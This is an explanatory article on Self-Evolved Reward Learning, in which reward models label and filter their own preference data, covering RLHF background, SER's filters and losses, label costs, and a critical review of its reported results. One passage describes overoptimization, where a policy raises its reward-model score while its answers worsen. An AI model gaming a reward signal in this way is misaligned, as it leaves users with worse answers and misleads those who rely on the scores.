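# Self-Evolved Reward Learning: reward models that label their own training data

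## Why a reward model would label its own data

Self-Evolved Reward Learning (SER) trains a reward model, which scores answers to a prompt, from a small number of human judgments. The model first learns from these judgments, then labels more examples itself. A filter keeps the labels with the highest confidence, and the model trains again on those. The cycle repeats a few times. Huang, Fan and colleagues at Fudan University, Peking University and Microsoft introduced the method in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* in November 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Their main result is that a reward model starting with 15% of a dataset's labels can end up about as accurate as one that had all of them.

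A reward model's own labels contain nothing that the model had not already computed, so it isn't obvious why training on them should work. Knowing what reward models are for and how they learn helps explain why it might.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers use reward models to turn a language model that merely continues text into one that gives answers people want. The standard recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors supplying the judgments. It has three steps:

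1. People write example answers, and a language model trains to imitate them. The result is the SFT model (for supervised fine-tuning). InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts here.
2. People compare different answers to the same prompt. A reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer that produces a single number, trains to score the preferred answers higher. This took 33,000 prompts.
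3. The SFT model, now called the policy, writes answers to another 31,000 prompts, which need no human labels. The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

No person looks at the answers in step 3, so the policy learns about quality only from the reward model's scores. If those scores are inaccurate, the policy can earn increasing reward while its answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the SFT model to limit this.

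Step 2 uses preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt and two answers. In a case study by Huang and colleagues, someone asks for help improving their handwriting. One answer offers to help and claims to come from a human handwriting expert. Another tells the person to practise writing and drawing a lot. Neither is much good, but most people would presumably pick the advice to practise. The pair is unlabelled until someone records that choice.

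Reward models usually learn from such records through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It converts the scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$ of two answers to a prompt $x$ into a probability that people prefer $y_1$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then minimises the pairwise loss, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one:

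$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose both handwriting answers score the same. The model then gives each a 50% chance of being the preferred one, and the loss is 0.69. If the advice to practise scores 2 points higher, its probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes hard to reverse the order. Only the difference matters: adding 10 to every score changes nothing. (SER itself trains with a variant of this loss that asks for a fixed margin between the two scores.)

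The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of pairs kept out of training in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Guessing scores 50%. The practical ceiling is well under 100%, because people disagree about which answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Their reward models predicted the preferences of labelers who had supplied training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, reported 73% agreement among researchers comparing summaries. On data like these, the useful range runs from 50% to somewhere in the 70s, so a gain of five points is large.

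### What a label costs

Huang and colleagues estimate that one human comparison costs $0.67, based on a Google Cloud rate of $0.11 per 50 words and an average of 304 words to read. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected about 118,000 comparisons at Anthropic for helpfulness alone, which would cost roughly $79,000 at that rate. The rate is for general crowdwork, and experts presumably cost much more. Comparisons also become outdated, because as a policy improves, its answers stop resembling the ones the reward model learned from. Bai and colleagues refreshed their data and models about once a week.

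A developer who runs short of labels can pay people for more or get them from a stronger language model. Huang and colleagues estimated that a label from GPT-4o cost about 1.4 cents, roughly a fiftieth as much as a human one. These labels can also be of decent quality. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model only on GPT-4's scores, and its choices matched human preferences 66.8% of the time on average across four datasets.

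The remaining option is for the reward model to label the data itself. The only cost is running the model, which Huang and colleagues estimate at about $0.00013 per pair.

Cost is a strong reason to choose self-labelling over human labelling, but a weak reason to choose it over labelling by a stronger model, since 100,000 labels from GPT-4o would have cost about $1,350. A better reason is that whoever is training the best model has no stronger model to use. Huang and colleagues also rightly worry that labels from experts or other AI systems introduce bias, but self-labels carry forward whatever bias the initial labels had.

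### How a model can learn from its own labels

The seed model is the reward model trained only on the initial labelled data. It scores both answers in an unlabelled pair, and the higher-scoring answer is recorded as the better one. This record is a self-label, which most of the literature calls a "pseudo-label".

Training a reward model on all of its own labels barely improves it. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, a close relative of SER from two months earlier, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn that the resulting model performs the same as the initial one. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) makes the same point about classifiers in general. With a pairwise loss, every self-label matches how the model already ranks the two answers, so training has no ranking to correct. It mostly pushes the scores further apart, and it treats near-ties as no less certain than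 clear wins.

SER therefore has to select among the self-labels, and it does so with a confidence filter, which keeps only pairs on which the model's scores are decisive enough. The filter helps only if decisive scores are right more often, and there is decent evidence that they are. Bai and colleagues measured their reward models' accuracy at different score gaps. For models trained on helpfulness data, the results closely followed the Bradley-Terry curve, which predicts 55% accuracy at a gap of 0.2 and 88% at a gap of 2.

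For example, if a seed model ranks 60% of 1,000 unlabelled pairs correctly, keeping all of its labels would put 400 wrong ones into the training set. If 200 of those pairs have a large gap and the model gets 85% of them right, keeping only those 200 would put in 30 wrong labels. The model would have ranked only about 54% of the 800 discarded pairs correctly, barely better than chance.

The surviving pairs are the ones the model already handles, so any gain in accuracy has to show up on other pairs. Retraining on clear cases strengthens the features that separate good answers from bad ones there, and depending on the data, some of those features may also decide closer cases. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) proves that self-training can reach high accuracy on the true labels if each class of examples is connected enough for correct labels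 to spread from an example to its neighbours. The proof also relies on a training term that keeps predictions stable under small changes to the input. SER has no such term, so the theorem offers an intuition for why SER might work but does not guarantee that it will.

If the wrong labels that get through are random, they partly cancel out. Suppose that 100 of the kept pairs have one answer that gives concrete steps and one that doesn't, and that the concrete answer is always truly better. Each self-label has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the rest. About 70 labels then push the score for concrete steps up and 30 push it down, a net push of 40 in the right direction. A model that learns one general rule from all 100 pairs will favour concrete steps, and will then rank even the 30 mislabelled pairs correctly. The risk that most of the labels are wrong falls as the number of pairs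 grows, from 16% with 5 pairs to under 2% with 25 and less than one in 10,000 with 101.

Something like this seems to happen with human labels. Anthropic researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. Yet the largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The natural explanation is that the model averaged over noisy labels, though the comparison rests on about 320 examples that Bai and colleagues suspected were a poor sample.

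Labeling errors cancel out only if they are independent, and a model's own errors often won't be. For example, crowdworkers at Anthropic often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. A seed model that has learned to reward links will make the same mistake on every such pair, and training on more of these pairs will reinforce it.

### The four datasets

Huang and colleagues tested SER on four existing preference datasets. All four came with labels, so the "unlabelled" data in the experiments are pairs whose labels SER doesn't use. Having the labels also let the researchers compare SER with a full-data model, which is trained on all of them.

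| Dataset | The two answers | Who decided which is better |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Replies by language models in a conversation | Crowdworkers |
| UltraFeedback | Answers by different language models | GPT-4 |
| Summarize (TL;DR) | Summaries of a Reddit post, by models or people | Hired labelers |
| StackOverflow | Answers by people to a technical question | Site users, through upvotes |

For HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset, crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate part of the data, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. SER uses only the helpfulness part. Bai and colleagues selected workers by the quality of their writing and did not filter them by how well their labels agreed with others', which probably accounts for some of the noise.

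The summaries come from Stiennon and colleagues, who trained their labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement throughout. Labelers matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, so these labels are probably cleaner. Stiennon and colleagues describe a release of 64,832 comparisons, while Huang and colleagues count 179,000. StackOverflow is far larger than the rest, though Huang and colleagues give its size as over 3 million pairs in their description and 31 million in their table of statistics. Its labels come from users' votes, which presumably depend on how many people saw an answer as well as on its quality.

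UltraFeedback needs the most care because its labels come from GPT-4 rather than people. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Huang and colleagues list GPT-4 as the source of the feedback, but elsewhere they describe the full-data comparison as training on "human-annotated data" for all four datasets. Accuracy on UltraFeedback measures agreement with GPT-4, so results there are weak evidence of how many human labels SER can replace.

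### From self-training to SER

Self-training is much older than language models of this kind. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training* traces an early version to Vladimir Vapnik's 1995 work. In language processing, *Cross-Task Knowledge-Constrained Self Training* (2009) described the basic loop, in which a model trains on a little labelled data, predicts labels for a lot of unlabelled data and retrains on its predictions. It said the method was popular but had "little theoretical support". It also described co-training, a related approach from the 1990s in which two separate models label data and only the examples they agree on go into the next round.

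In January 2024, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), from Meta and New York University, gave a prominent example of this idea in chat model training by dropping the separate reward model. The policy, built on Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each prompt and then graded them itself, following instructions to award up to five points. The best and worst answers became a preference pair, and the policy trained directly on these pairs with an algorithm called Direct Preference Optimization. Over two rounds, the agreement between its grades and human rankings rose modestly, from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. A much bigger rise, from 65.1% to 78.7%, came before any self-labelling, when the researchers added 1,630 examples of grading that they had checked against human rankings. They ran only three iterations, and the average answer more than doubled in length,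 which may have inflated the policy's scores in other tests.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the policy improves while its grading stagnates, and describes a successor, Meta-Rewarding, that also trains the grading.

SER first trains a separate reward model through several loops of self-labelling, filtering and retraining on a fixed collection of answers, and only then uses PPO to train a policy against it. Changes in the policy therefore can't affect the reward model's training data, but the reward model is never trained on the answers it will later have to score. Huang and colleagues suggest alternating between reward model training and policy training, with each improved policy writing new answers for the reward model to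 label, but they did not try this because PPO takes so much computation.

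## How to run the loop, step by step

To run SER, a developer needs an SFT model and a set of preference pairs, some of them labelled. Huang and colleagues split each dataset three ways: 30% of the pairs went to training the SFT model, 65% to the reward model and 5% to PPO. From there, SER has six steps:

1. Train the seed model on the labels of a random 15% of the reward-model pairs.
2. Score both answers in every remaining pair. The model reads one answer at a time, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns its raw score into a number between 0 and 1, which Huang and colleagues treat as the probability that the answer is "good".
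3. Determine the status. Status 1 applies if enough pairs have one answer above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. Otherwise, Status 2 applies if enough pairs have scores at least 0.3 apart. On HH-RLHF, "enough" meant about 600.
4. Keep the pairs that meet the condition for that status, and label the higher-scoring answer in each as the better one.
5. Retrain the reward model on these pairs plus the training data from earlier loops, then return to step 2.
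6. Stop when neither status finds enough pairs, and use PPO to train the policy against the final reward model.

The main experiments ran three loops, using Status 1 in the first two and Status 2 in the third. Huang and colleagues compare this order to a curriculum, in which the model learns to tell good answers from bad ones before it learns to compare answers of similar quality.

### The loss and the training settings

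Retraining uses a margin loss. If $s_w$ is the score of the answer labelled better, $s_l$ the score of the other and $m$ the margin, the loss for one pair is

$$\text{loss} = \max\big(0,\; m - (s_w - s_l)\big)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling slightly as the two scores move apart, whereas the margin loss reaches zero once the gap is $m$, and the pair then stops affecting the model. This suits self-labels fairly well, because a wrong label can push two scores apart only up to the margin. The published formula for the margin loss subtracts the second answer's score from the first's, so the code has to put the self-labelled winner first in each pair.

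The reward model starts from the SFT model and trains with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Huang and colleagues give these settings:

| Setting | SFT model | Reward model | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $2\times10^{-5}$, cosine decay | $2\times10^{-5}$, linear decay | $1.4\times10^{-5}$ |
| Epochs | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Batch size | 16 | 4 (2 for the 70B model) | 8 |
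| Other | Loss on answer tokens only | LoRA rank 8, alpha 32, dropout 0.1 | Answers of 256 tokens |

Eight A100 GPUs were enough for the reward models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, while the 70-billion-parameter one took 32.

Huang and colleagues describe their PPO as modified, but the objective they print is the standard one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

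Here $\rho$ is the probability of an answer under the updated policy divided by its probability under the previous one, and $A$ is the advantage, or how much better the answer scored than expected. Clipping removes any incentive to move $\rho$ outside the range $1\pm\epsilon$ in one update. A penalty for drifting from the SFT model starts with a coefficient of 0.2, and the reward ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. On HH-RLHF, the policy's reward levelled off after about 1,200 steps.

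If the reward is the 0-to-1 score minus 0.5, it flattens as the raw score becomes extreme. Raising an answer's raw score from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03. The policy gains little by pushing raw scores to extremes, which might limit overoptimization somewhat.

### Three pairs as an example

Suppose the seed model has scored three unlabelled pairs. The last column gives the probability that the higher-scoring answer is better, calculated by converting the scores back to raw scores and applying the Bradley-Terry formula.

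| Scores | Gap | Status 1 | Status 2 | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 and 0.41 | 0.21 | Pass | Fail | 70% |
| 0.93 and 0.58 | 0.35 | Fail | Pass | 91% |
| 0.52 and 0.47 | 0.05 | Fail | Fail | 55% |

The first pair passes Status 1 because one score is below 0.45 and the other is above 0.55. The second fails Status 1 because both answers count as good, though the gap between their scores is large enough for Status 2. The third also fails Status 1 because both scores are between 0.45 and 0.55.

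If the model is in Status 1, only the first pair enters the training set. Huang and colleagues don't state their margin, so this example uses 0.5. The loss is then 0.5 − 0.21 = 0.29, and training raises the pair's first score and lowers its second. The loss falls to 0.15 if the scores reach 0.70 and 0.35, and to zero if they reach 0.76 and 0.25.

The filter can't select the second pair until a loop in Status 2, even though the model's confidence is much higher for that pair than for the first. This is odd for a filter meant to select the clearest cases first.

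### What the filter selects

Status 1 is a loose filter. The least decisive pair it admits has scores just above 0.55 and just below 0.45, which is a raw gap of 0.4 and an implied probability of 60%. If the scores are well calibrated, about four in ten of the self-labels at that edge are wrong. (Most admitted pairs will be some way from the edge, so the overall error rate should be lower.)

Status 2 is much stricter. A gap of 0.3 implies a probability of at least 77.5%, the value when the scores are evenly spaced around 0.5, at 0.65 and 0.35. The same gap implies a higher probability nearer the ends of the scale, such as 98% for scores of 0.99 and 0.69.

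The Status 2 filter selects only pairs that the model already separates widely, although Huang and colleagues describe Status 2 as the harder task of learning subtle differences between answers that are both good or both bad. Two good answers scored 0.93 and 0.85 never pass, but two scored 0.93 and 0.58 do. Status 2 adds clear pairs that Status 1 missed because both scores were on the same side of the scale or one was in the middle band. These pairs may well be useful, since they are a different kind of example, but a rise in accuracy after the switch to Status 2 is weak evidence that the model has learned from hard cases.

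These percentages assume that the scores behave like Bradley-Terry scores, which a margin loss doesn't guarantee. It would be better to check the percentages by measuring how often the model is right on labelled pairs at each size of score gap.

A deeper problem with Status 1 is that it applies fixed cut-offs to single answers, while the training loss depends only on the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt. The *PerSPL* paper (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for fitting reward models to individual users, illustrates this with two prompts. The answers to the first have raw scores of 101 and 100, and the answers to the second have 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but any cut-off between 1 and 100 would label both answers to the first prompt good and both answers to the second bad.

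Much smaller shifts can change the result of SER's filter. Adding 1 to both raw scores in the first example pair turns 0.62 and 0.41 into 0.82 and 0.65. The implied probability is still 70%, but the pair now qualifies for neither status. Whether a clear pair passes the filter therefore depends partly on how high the model scores answers to that prompt in general.

Xu and colleagues deal with this by adding a penalty that pulls the average of each labelled pair's two scores towards zero. They need comparable scores because their unlabelled data consist of single answers. SER always has both answers, so it could avoid the problem by filtering on the implied probability that one is better, which depends only on the difference between their scores. He and colleagues do something similar. Their model reads both answers together and gives a probability that one is better, and they keep the label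 if this probability is at least 80%. Only the second of the three example pairs would pass under that rule.

Huang and colleagues chose thresholds of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.3 because they improved the reward model most consistently. A weaker seed model might need stricter thresholds, since its labels would be wrong more often.

### What the user has to decide

Huang and colleagues leave several choices open, and some of them affect whether the loop works at all.

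The most basic setting is the margin. If retraining continues from the current weights, the model learns nothing from a pair whose gap already exceeds the margin, because the loss is zero. All Status 2 pairs have a gap of about 0.3 or more, so a margin of 0.3 would make the first pass over them pointless. With a margin near 1, the model keeps pushing the scores in every pair towards 0 and 1, including the mislabelled pairs. Starting around 0.5 seems reasonable. The margin's effect also depends on whether the loss uses raw scores or scores between 0 and 1, which Huang and colleagues write the same way. A margin of 0.5 requires at least 90% confidence on the 0-to-1 scale but only 62% on raw scores.

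Status 2 has two thresholds. The first, a gap of 0.3, determines the status. The second, which has no stated value, determines which pairs to keep. Setting both to 0.3 is simplest and guarantees that the pairs counted are the pairs used. Raising the second threshold would give cleaner labels, while lowering it would better fit the stated aim of learning from similar answers but make more of the labels wrong.

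Huang and colleagues are also unclear about what to count when determining the status. Their explanation of Status 1 refers to confident predictions about single answers, but their filter (Equation 4) requires one good and one bad answer to the same prompt. The two counts can differ greatly. For example, a model that scores every answer above 0.55 makes thousands of confident predictions but yields no Status 1 pairs. Their text also says to count in the unlabelled data, while their pseudocode (Algorithm 1) uses a validation set. Counting pairs in the unlabelled data makes more sense, because the next loop will train on those pairs.

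#### Reusing pairs and labels

The biggest gap is what happens to a pair after the model has trained on it. Retraining pushes the pair's two scores further apart, so a pair that passed Status 1 once will almost certainly pass again. If such pairs stay in the pool, it's hard to see why the model would ever leave Status 1. On HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, SER has roughly 65,000 unlabelled pairs, and fewer than 1% of them would have to qualify for the model to move on.

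In He and colleagues' method, every pair stays in the pool, and the number of confident self-labels for one model rose from about 135,000 in the first round to 231,000 in the second, then held steady at 228,000. In SER, by contrast, the first loop generally selected the most pairs, which suggests that used pairs left the pool, though Huang and colleagues don't say so. Another possibility is that they changed the status by hand.

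If used pairs leave the pool, their labels presumably stay fixed. *GRAM-R²* (2025), which trains reward models that write out their reasoning, similarly labels a new batch of data each round and adds it to the earlier ones. Fixed labels make the process more stable, because a model that starts to go wrong can't change its older labels. But they also keep the seed model's mistakes in the training data permanently, and the seed model is probably the least accurate labeler in the process.

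He and colleagues instead relabel all the unlabelled data in every round, so a better model can correct earlier mistakes. It may not correct them, though, because a model trained on a wrong label tends to repeat it. Xu and colleagues also replace their self-labels each round, and they restart the reward model from random weights rather than the previous round's. For SER, the equivalent would be to go back to the SFT model at the start of each loop, which takes more training but seems worth trying. *ConsistRM* (2026) stores the labels from every round and averages them, so one bad round can't easily overturn a label.

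SER's stopping rule works only if used pairs leave the pool, so a user who prefers to relabel everything should fix the number of rounds in advance, as He and colleagues do, or stop when accuracy on labelled pairs no longer improves.

The human labels should stay in the training set throughout. The formula in Huang et al. combines the current loop's pairs with those of the previous loop. Taken literally, it would drop the human labels from the second loop onwards, and the model would then learn only from its own labels. But they refer to "previous loops" in the plural, so they probably kept everything. He et al. explicitly start each round's training set with all the human labels. There is little reason to do otherwise, because only these labels can differ from the model's own judgments.

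#### Labels for tuning

You need labelled pairs to measure which thresholds improve the reward model most. Huang and colleagues don't say which pairs they used. Their three-way data split has no separate validation set, and they describe the same accuracy curves as validation results in the text and as test results in the figure. If they tuned the thresholds on the test data, the reported accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

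Anyone tuning SER on new data should set aside a large set of labelled pairs for comparing settings. At 70% accuracy, a sample of 500 pairs has a standard error of about two points, which is enough to hide a small difference between two settings. A sample of 2,000 pairs reduces the standard error to about one point.

### How many labels SER used

The headline figure of 15% covers only the labels used to train the seed model. It is 15% of the 65% of the dataset set aside for reward modelling, or just under 10% of the whole dataset. Huang and colleagues also used labels to train the SFT model, which learned from the preferred answer in each pair in another 30% of the dataset. In all, SER used about 40% of the labels.

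However, Huang and colleagues describe the 15% in two ways: as a share of the reward-model data when they explain the split, and as a share of the overall dataset elsewhere. The second reading raises the total to 45%. On HH-RLHF, the total is roughly 47,000 labels under the first reading and 53,000 under the second, compared with about 112,000 for the full-data model and its SFT model together.

Whether the SFT labels should count depends on the model the user starts with. Supervised fine-tuning needs good answers, but these don't have to come from comparisons, and a developer who already has a capable chat model can skip this step. Starting SER and the full-data model from the same SFT model also makes that part of their comparison fair. But someone who starts from a base model with only 15% of a dataset labelled would not be reproducing the experiment. Their SFT model would be trained on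 far fewer preferred answers, and the reward model built on it might be a worse labeler.

It is also hard to tell from a percentage how many labels a new project needs. On the first reading, the seed model for HH-RLHF learned from about 11,500 labelled pairs, and the one for StackOverflow from about 290,000, using the lower of the two sizes given for that dataset. He and colleagues started with 43,750 labels for Llama 3 8B and 175,000 for the smaller Gemma 2B. They gave Llama fewer because a larger share tended to use up its capacity to learn, so the unlabelled data could add little. Many projects would most like to use SER with a few hundred labels, but none of these experiments shows that it works with so few.

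## What the experiments showed

Huang and colleagues ran SER on all four datasets, starting from three language models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. The final reward model was more accurate than the seed model in every case, by an average of 7.88 percentage points, and was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the full-data model.

### Accuracy on the four datasets

Llama 3 8B had these results on two of the datasets:

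| Dataset | Seed model | SER | Full-data model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness only) | 56.90% | 68.56% | 70.45% | 86% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.54% | 74.46% | 73.92% | 105% |

These gains are large for such noisy data. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) puts the accuracy ceiling for the HH-RLHF and Summarize test sets at 60 to 70%. The full-data model was therefore about as accurate on HH-RLHF as a reward model can get, and SER came within two points of it. UltraFeedback probably has a higher ceiling because GPT-4 produced all its labels.

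On Summarize, the three seed models scored between 55.8% and 63.2%. Mistral had the best SER result there relative to training on the full data, scoring 1.93 points higher. With SER, Mistral also scored 0.13 points higher than with full-data training on HH-RLHF.

SER had much less room to improve the seed models on StackOverflow, presumably because 15% of such a large dataset is already hundreds of thousands of pairs. The seed model was about level with the full-data model for Llama 3 8B, 1.6 points behind for Mistral and 3.6 points behind for Llama 2 13B. SER added 1.8, 1.3 and 4.1 points respectively.

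The overall averages seem to include StackOverflow. If they do, leaving it out raises the average gain over the seed model to about 9.6 points but also doubles the average shortfall against full data to about 0.6. Llama 2 13B's shortfall grows from 1.07 points to about 1.6.

Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models gain more from SER. This holds on StackOverflow, but overall the largest model, Llama 2 13B, gained the least (6.76 points, against 7.74 for Mistral 7B and 8.94 for Llama 3 8B). The three models also differ in much more than size, so the comparison can't show much about the effect of scale.

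### What each loop added

The first loop improved accuracy in every setup that Huang and colleagues plotted, by 4.54 points on average, and generally helped the most. The second loop, still in Status 1, added the least, and Llama 2 13B lost accuracy on UltraFeedback in that loop. Accuracy rose again in the third loop, after the switch to Status 2. Over all loops, SER typically used about half as many training pairs as the full-data model.

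Llama 2 13B's drop in accuracy is hard to reconcile with a theorem in the paper's appendix, which states that accuracy never falls from one loop to the next. The proof assumes that the model's confident labels are right more than half the time and that training on such labels can't make the model worse, but the second assumption is what the theorem is supposed to prove.

Huang and colleagues credit the recovery in the third loop to the change of filter, and they call the use of different learning states "essential". Their experiments can't show this, because they didn't run a third loop in Status 1 or use Status 2 from the start. The third loop might have helped under either filter. They also didn't test SER without any filter. The warning from He and colleagues about unfiltered self-labels gives good reason to expect that version to do badly, but it doesn't show how much SER's particular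 filter contributes.

As further evidence for the switch, Huang and colleagues show that the gaps between the two scores in a pair grew in the third loop. But the margin loss pushes the scores in each training pair apart whether or not the self-label is correct, so wider gaps don't show that the model got better at judging answers.

The seed model may not have been a fair baseline. It trained for two epochs on 15% of the data, while SER's final model had several further rounds of training, probably with the human labels included each time. The seed model scored 57% after learning from about 11,500 pairs, and it may have needed more training. If so, some of SER's gain would come from the extra passes over the human labels rather than from the self-labels. Training the seed model on its original labels for as many steps as SER takes would settle this. That comparison is a good first step for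 anyone trying SER, since it needs no new data.

### What the accuracy cost

Huang and colleagues also compared the cost of several ways to label HH-RLHF, again with Llama 3 8B. The costs below are averages over all pairs in the reward-model data, including those without paid labels.

| Source of labels | Cost per pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All human | $0.668 | 70.45% |
| 60% human, then SER | $0.402 | 71.83% |
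| 15% human, then SER | $0.100 | 68.56% |
| 15% GPT-4o, then SER | $0.002 | 67.64% |

For the roughly 77,000 pairs in this part of HH-RLHF, human labels would cost about $51,000, and SER with 15% human labels would cost about $7,700. Almost all of that pays for the initial labels, and running the reward model over the data three times adds about $30. These figures exclude the labels used for the SFT model and the computing cost of training, which Huang and colleagues describe as comparable to that of training on the full dataset.

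Replacing the human labels on 15% of the pairs with GPT-4o's lowered accuracy by less than a point and cut the cost by about 98%. At the paper's prices, GPT-4o could label every pair for about $1,000, roughly a seventh of the cost of SER with human labels. Huang and colleagues didn't compare this with having GPT-4o label only 15%.

Labelling the whole dataset with GPT-4o would probably do at least as well as the last row of the table, because the seed model in that row is a small model that imitates GPT-4o. SER would then save only about $850 on a dataset of this size, which hardly seems enough to justify running and checking the loop.

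The saving over human labels could be much larger in specialised fields. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) cites expert labour costs as high as $10 to $30 per comparison. At $20 each, labelling all 77,000 pairs would cost about $1.5 million, and labelling 15% of them about $230,000. GPT-4o would still cost about $1,000, so the choice would depend on whether it could judge specialised material well enough. Results on HH-RLHF offer little evidence on that, because the dataset consists of everyday conversations.

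The run with 60% human labels beat the full-data model by 1.38 points. The gain might be real, since the reward model's own labels could be less noisy than the crowdworkers' labels they replaced. But there is no result for 60% human labels without SER, so it isn't clear how much SER added. The lead is also small. If the test set has about 6,200 pairs, like the HH-RLHF helpfulness test data that Lambert and colleagues use, sampling error alone is about 0.6 points for each model.

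### RewardBench

A reward model can do well on test pairs from its own dataset and fail elsewhere. Huang and colleagues checked for this with RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts from Lambert and colleagues. Each prompt has two answers, one of which people have verified to be better.

The prompts fall into four sections. Chat has fairly easy comparisons, while Chat Hard has trick questions and answers that look good but respond to a slightly different prompt. Safety tests whether the model prefers a refusal when the request is harmful and an answer when it is harmless. Reasoning pairs correct mathematics and code with incorrect versions.

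These are the scores of the reward models trained on UltraFeedback. Huang and colleagues don't report the last column, which is a simple mean of the four sections.

| Model | Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Reported average | Simple mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Seed | 70.7 | 44.1 | 52.2 | 69.7 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| | SER | 97.2 | 58.2 | 67.8 | 75.0 | 72.3 | 74.6 |
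| | Full data | 95.5 | 58.5 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 75.9 | 73.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Seed | 55.9 | 51.3 | 59.4 | 63.2 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| | SER | 85.5 | 57.1 | 64.5 | 62.0 | 72.0 | 67.3 |
| | Full data | 93.8 | 52.4 | 64.1 | 60.3 | 66.8 | 67.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | Seed | 82.7 | 45.2 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 56.3 | 63.2 |
| | SER | 92.4 | 52.7 | 66.0 | 71.8 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| | Full data | 95.5 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 63.7 | 74.1 | 70.5 |

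Several of the reported averages are far from the simple mean. The benchmark's weighting could in principle explain this, because its official score includes a fifth section, Prior Sets, which contains test data from older preference datasets and counts half as much as the others:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}$$

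Solving for Prior Sets shows that the weighting can't be the whole explanation. Mistral with SER would need 110% on Prior Sets to reach its reported average, and Llama 2 13B with full data would need 103%. Llama 2 13B's seed model would need to have scored about 1%, far worse than guessing. (Its reported average is identical to that of Mistral's seed model, so this one may be a copying mistake.)

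The errors change the comparison with full data. In the reported averages, SER is 5.2 points ahead of full data for Mistral and 3.6 points behind for both Llama models. By the simple mean, it is 0.4 points behind for Mistral, 1.2 ahead for Llama 3 8B and 0.2 ahead for Llama 2 13B. SER therefore roughly matches full data on all three models. Its gains of 7.5 to 15.4 points over the seed models are well beyond sampling error.

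The results varied considerably between sections, which the averages don't show. On Safety, Llama 3 8B scored 67.8 with SER and 73.9 with full data, and Llama 2 13B didn't improve on its seed model. On Chat, Mistral with SER scored 8.3 points lower than with full data, although Huang and colleagues describe the results on the two chat sections as nearly identical. SER did better than full data on Reasoning, by 9.6 points for Llama 3 8B and 8.1 for Llama 2 13B. The reason is unclear, but Llama 3 8B scored worse on Reasoning when trained on all the labels than when trained on 15% of them, so UltraFeedback's labels may be a poor guide to mathematics and code.

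None of these models was especially strong for its time. FsfairX, another reward model built on Llama 3, scored 83.6 overall and 87.8 on Safety when Lambert and colleagues published the benchmark. A reward model that will be used to teach a policy when to refuse is worth testing separately for that ability.

RewardBench scores also do not reliably predict how useful a reward model will be in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after reinforcement learning. SER's models are well below that level, so the finding may not apply to them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. Its scores correlate strongly with performance in later use, so it would be a better choice for a new test of SER.

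### The policies trained with SER

Huang and colleagues used PPO to train policies against SER's reward models and the full-data ones. GPT-4o then graded the answers on a five-point scale, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expert quality. The scale is coarse, so it produces many ties. In the handwriting example, the answers from the SER and full-data policies each got 2 points, and the SFT model's answer got 1.

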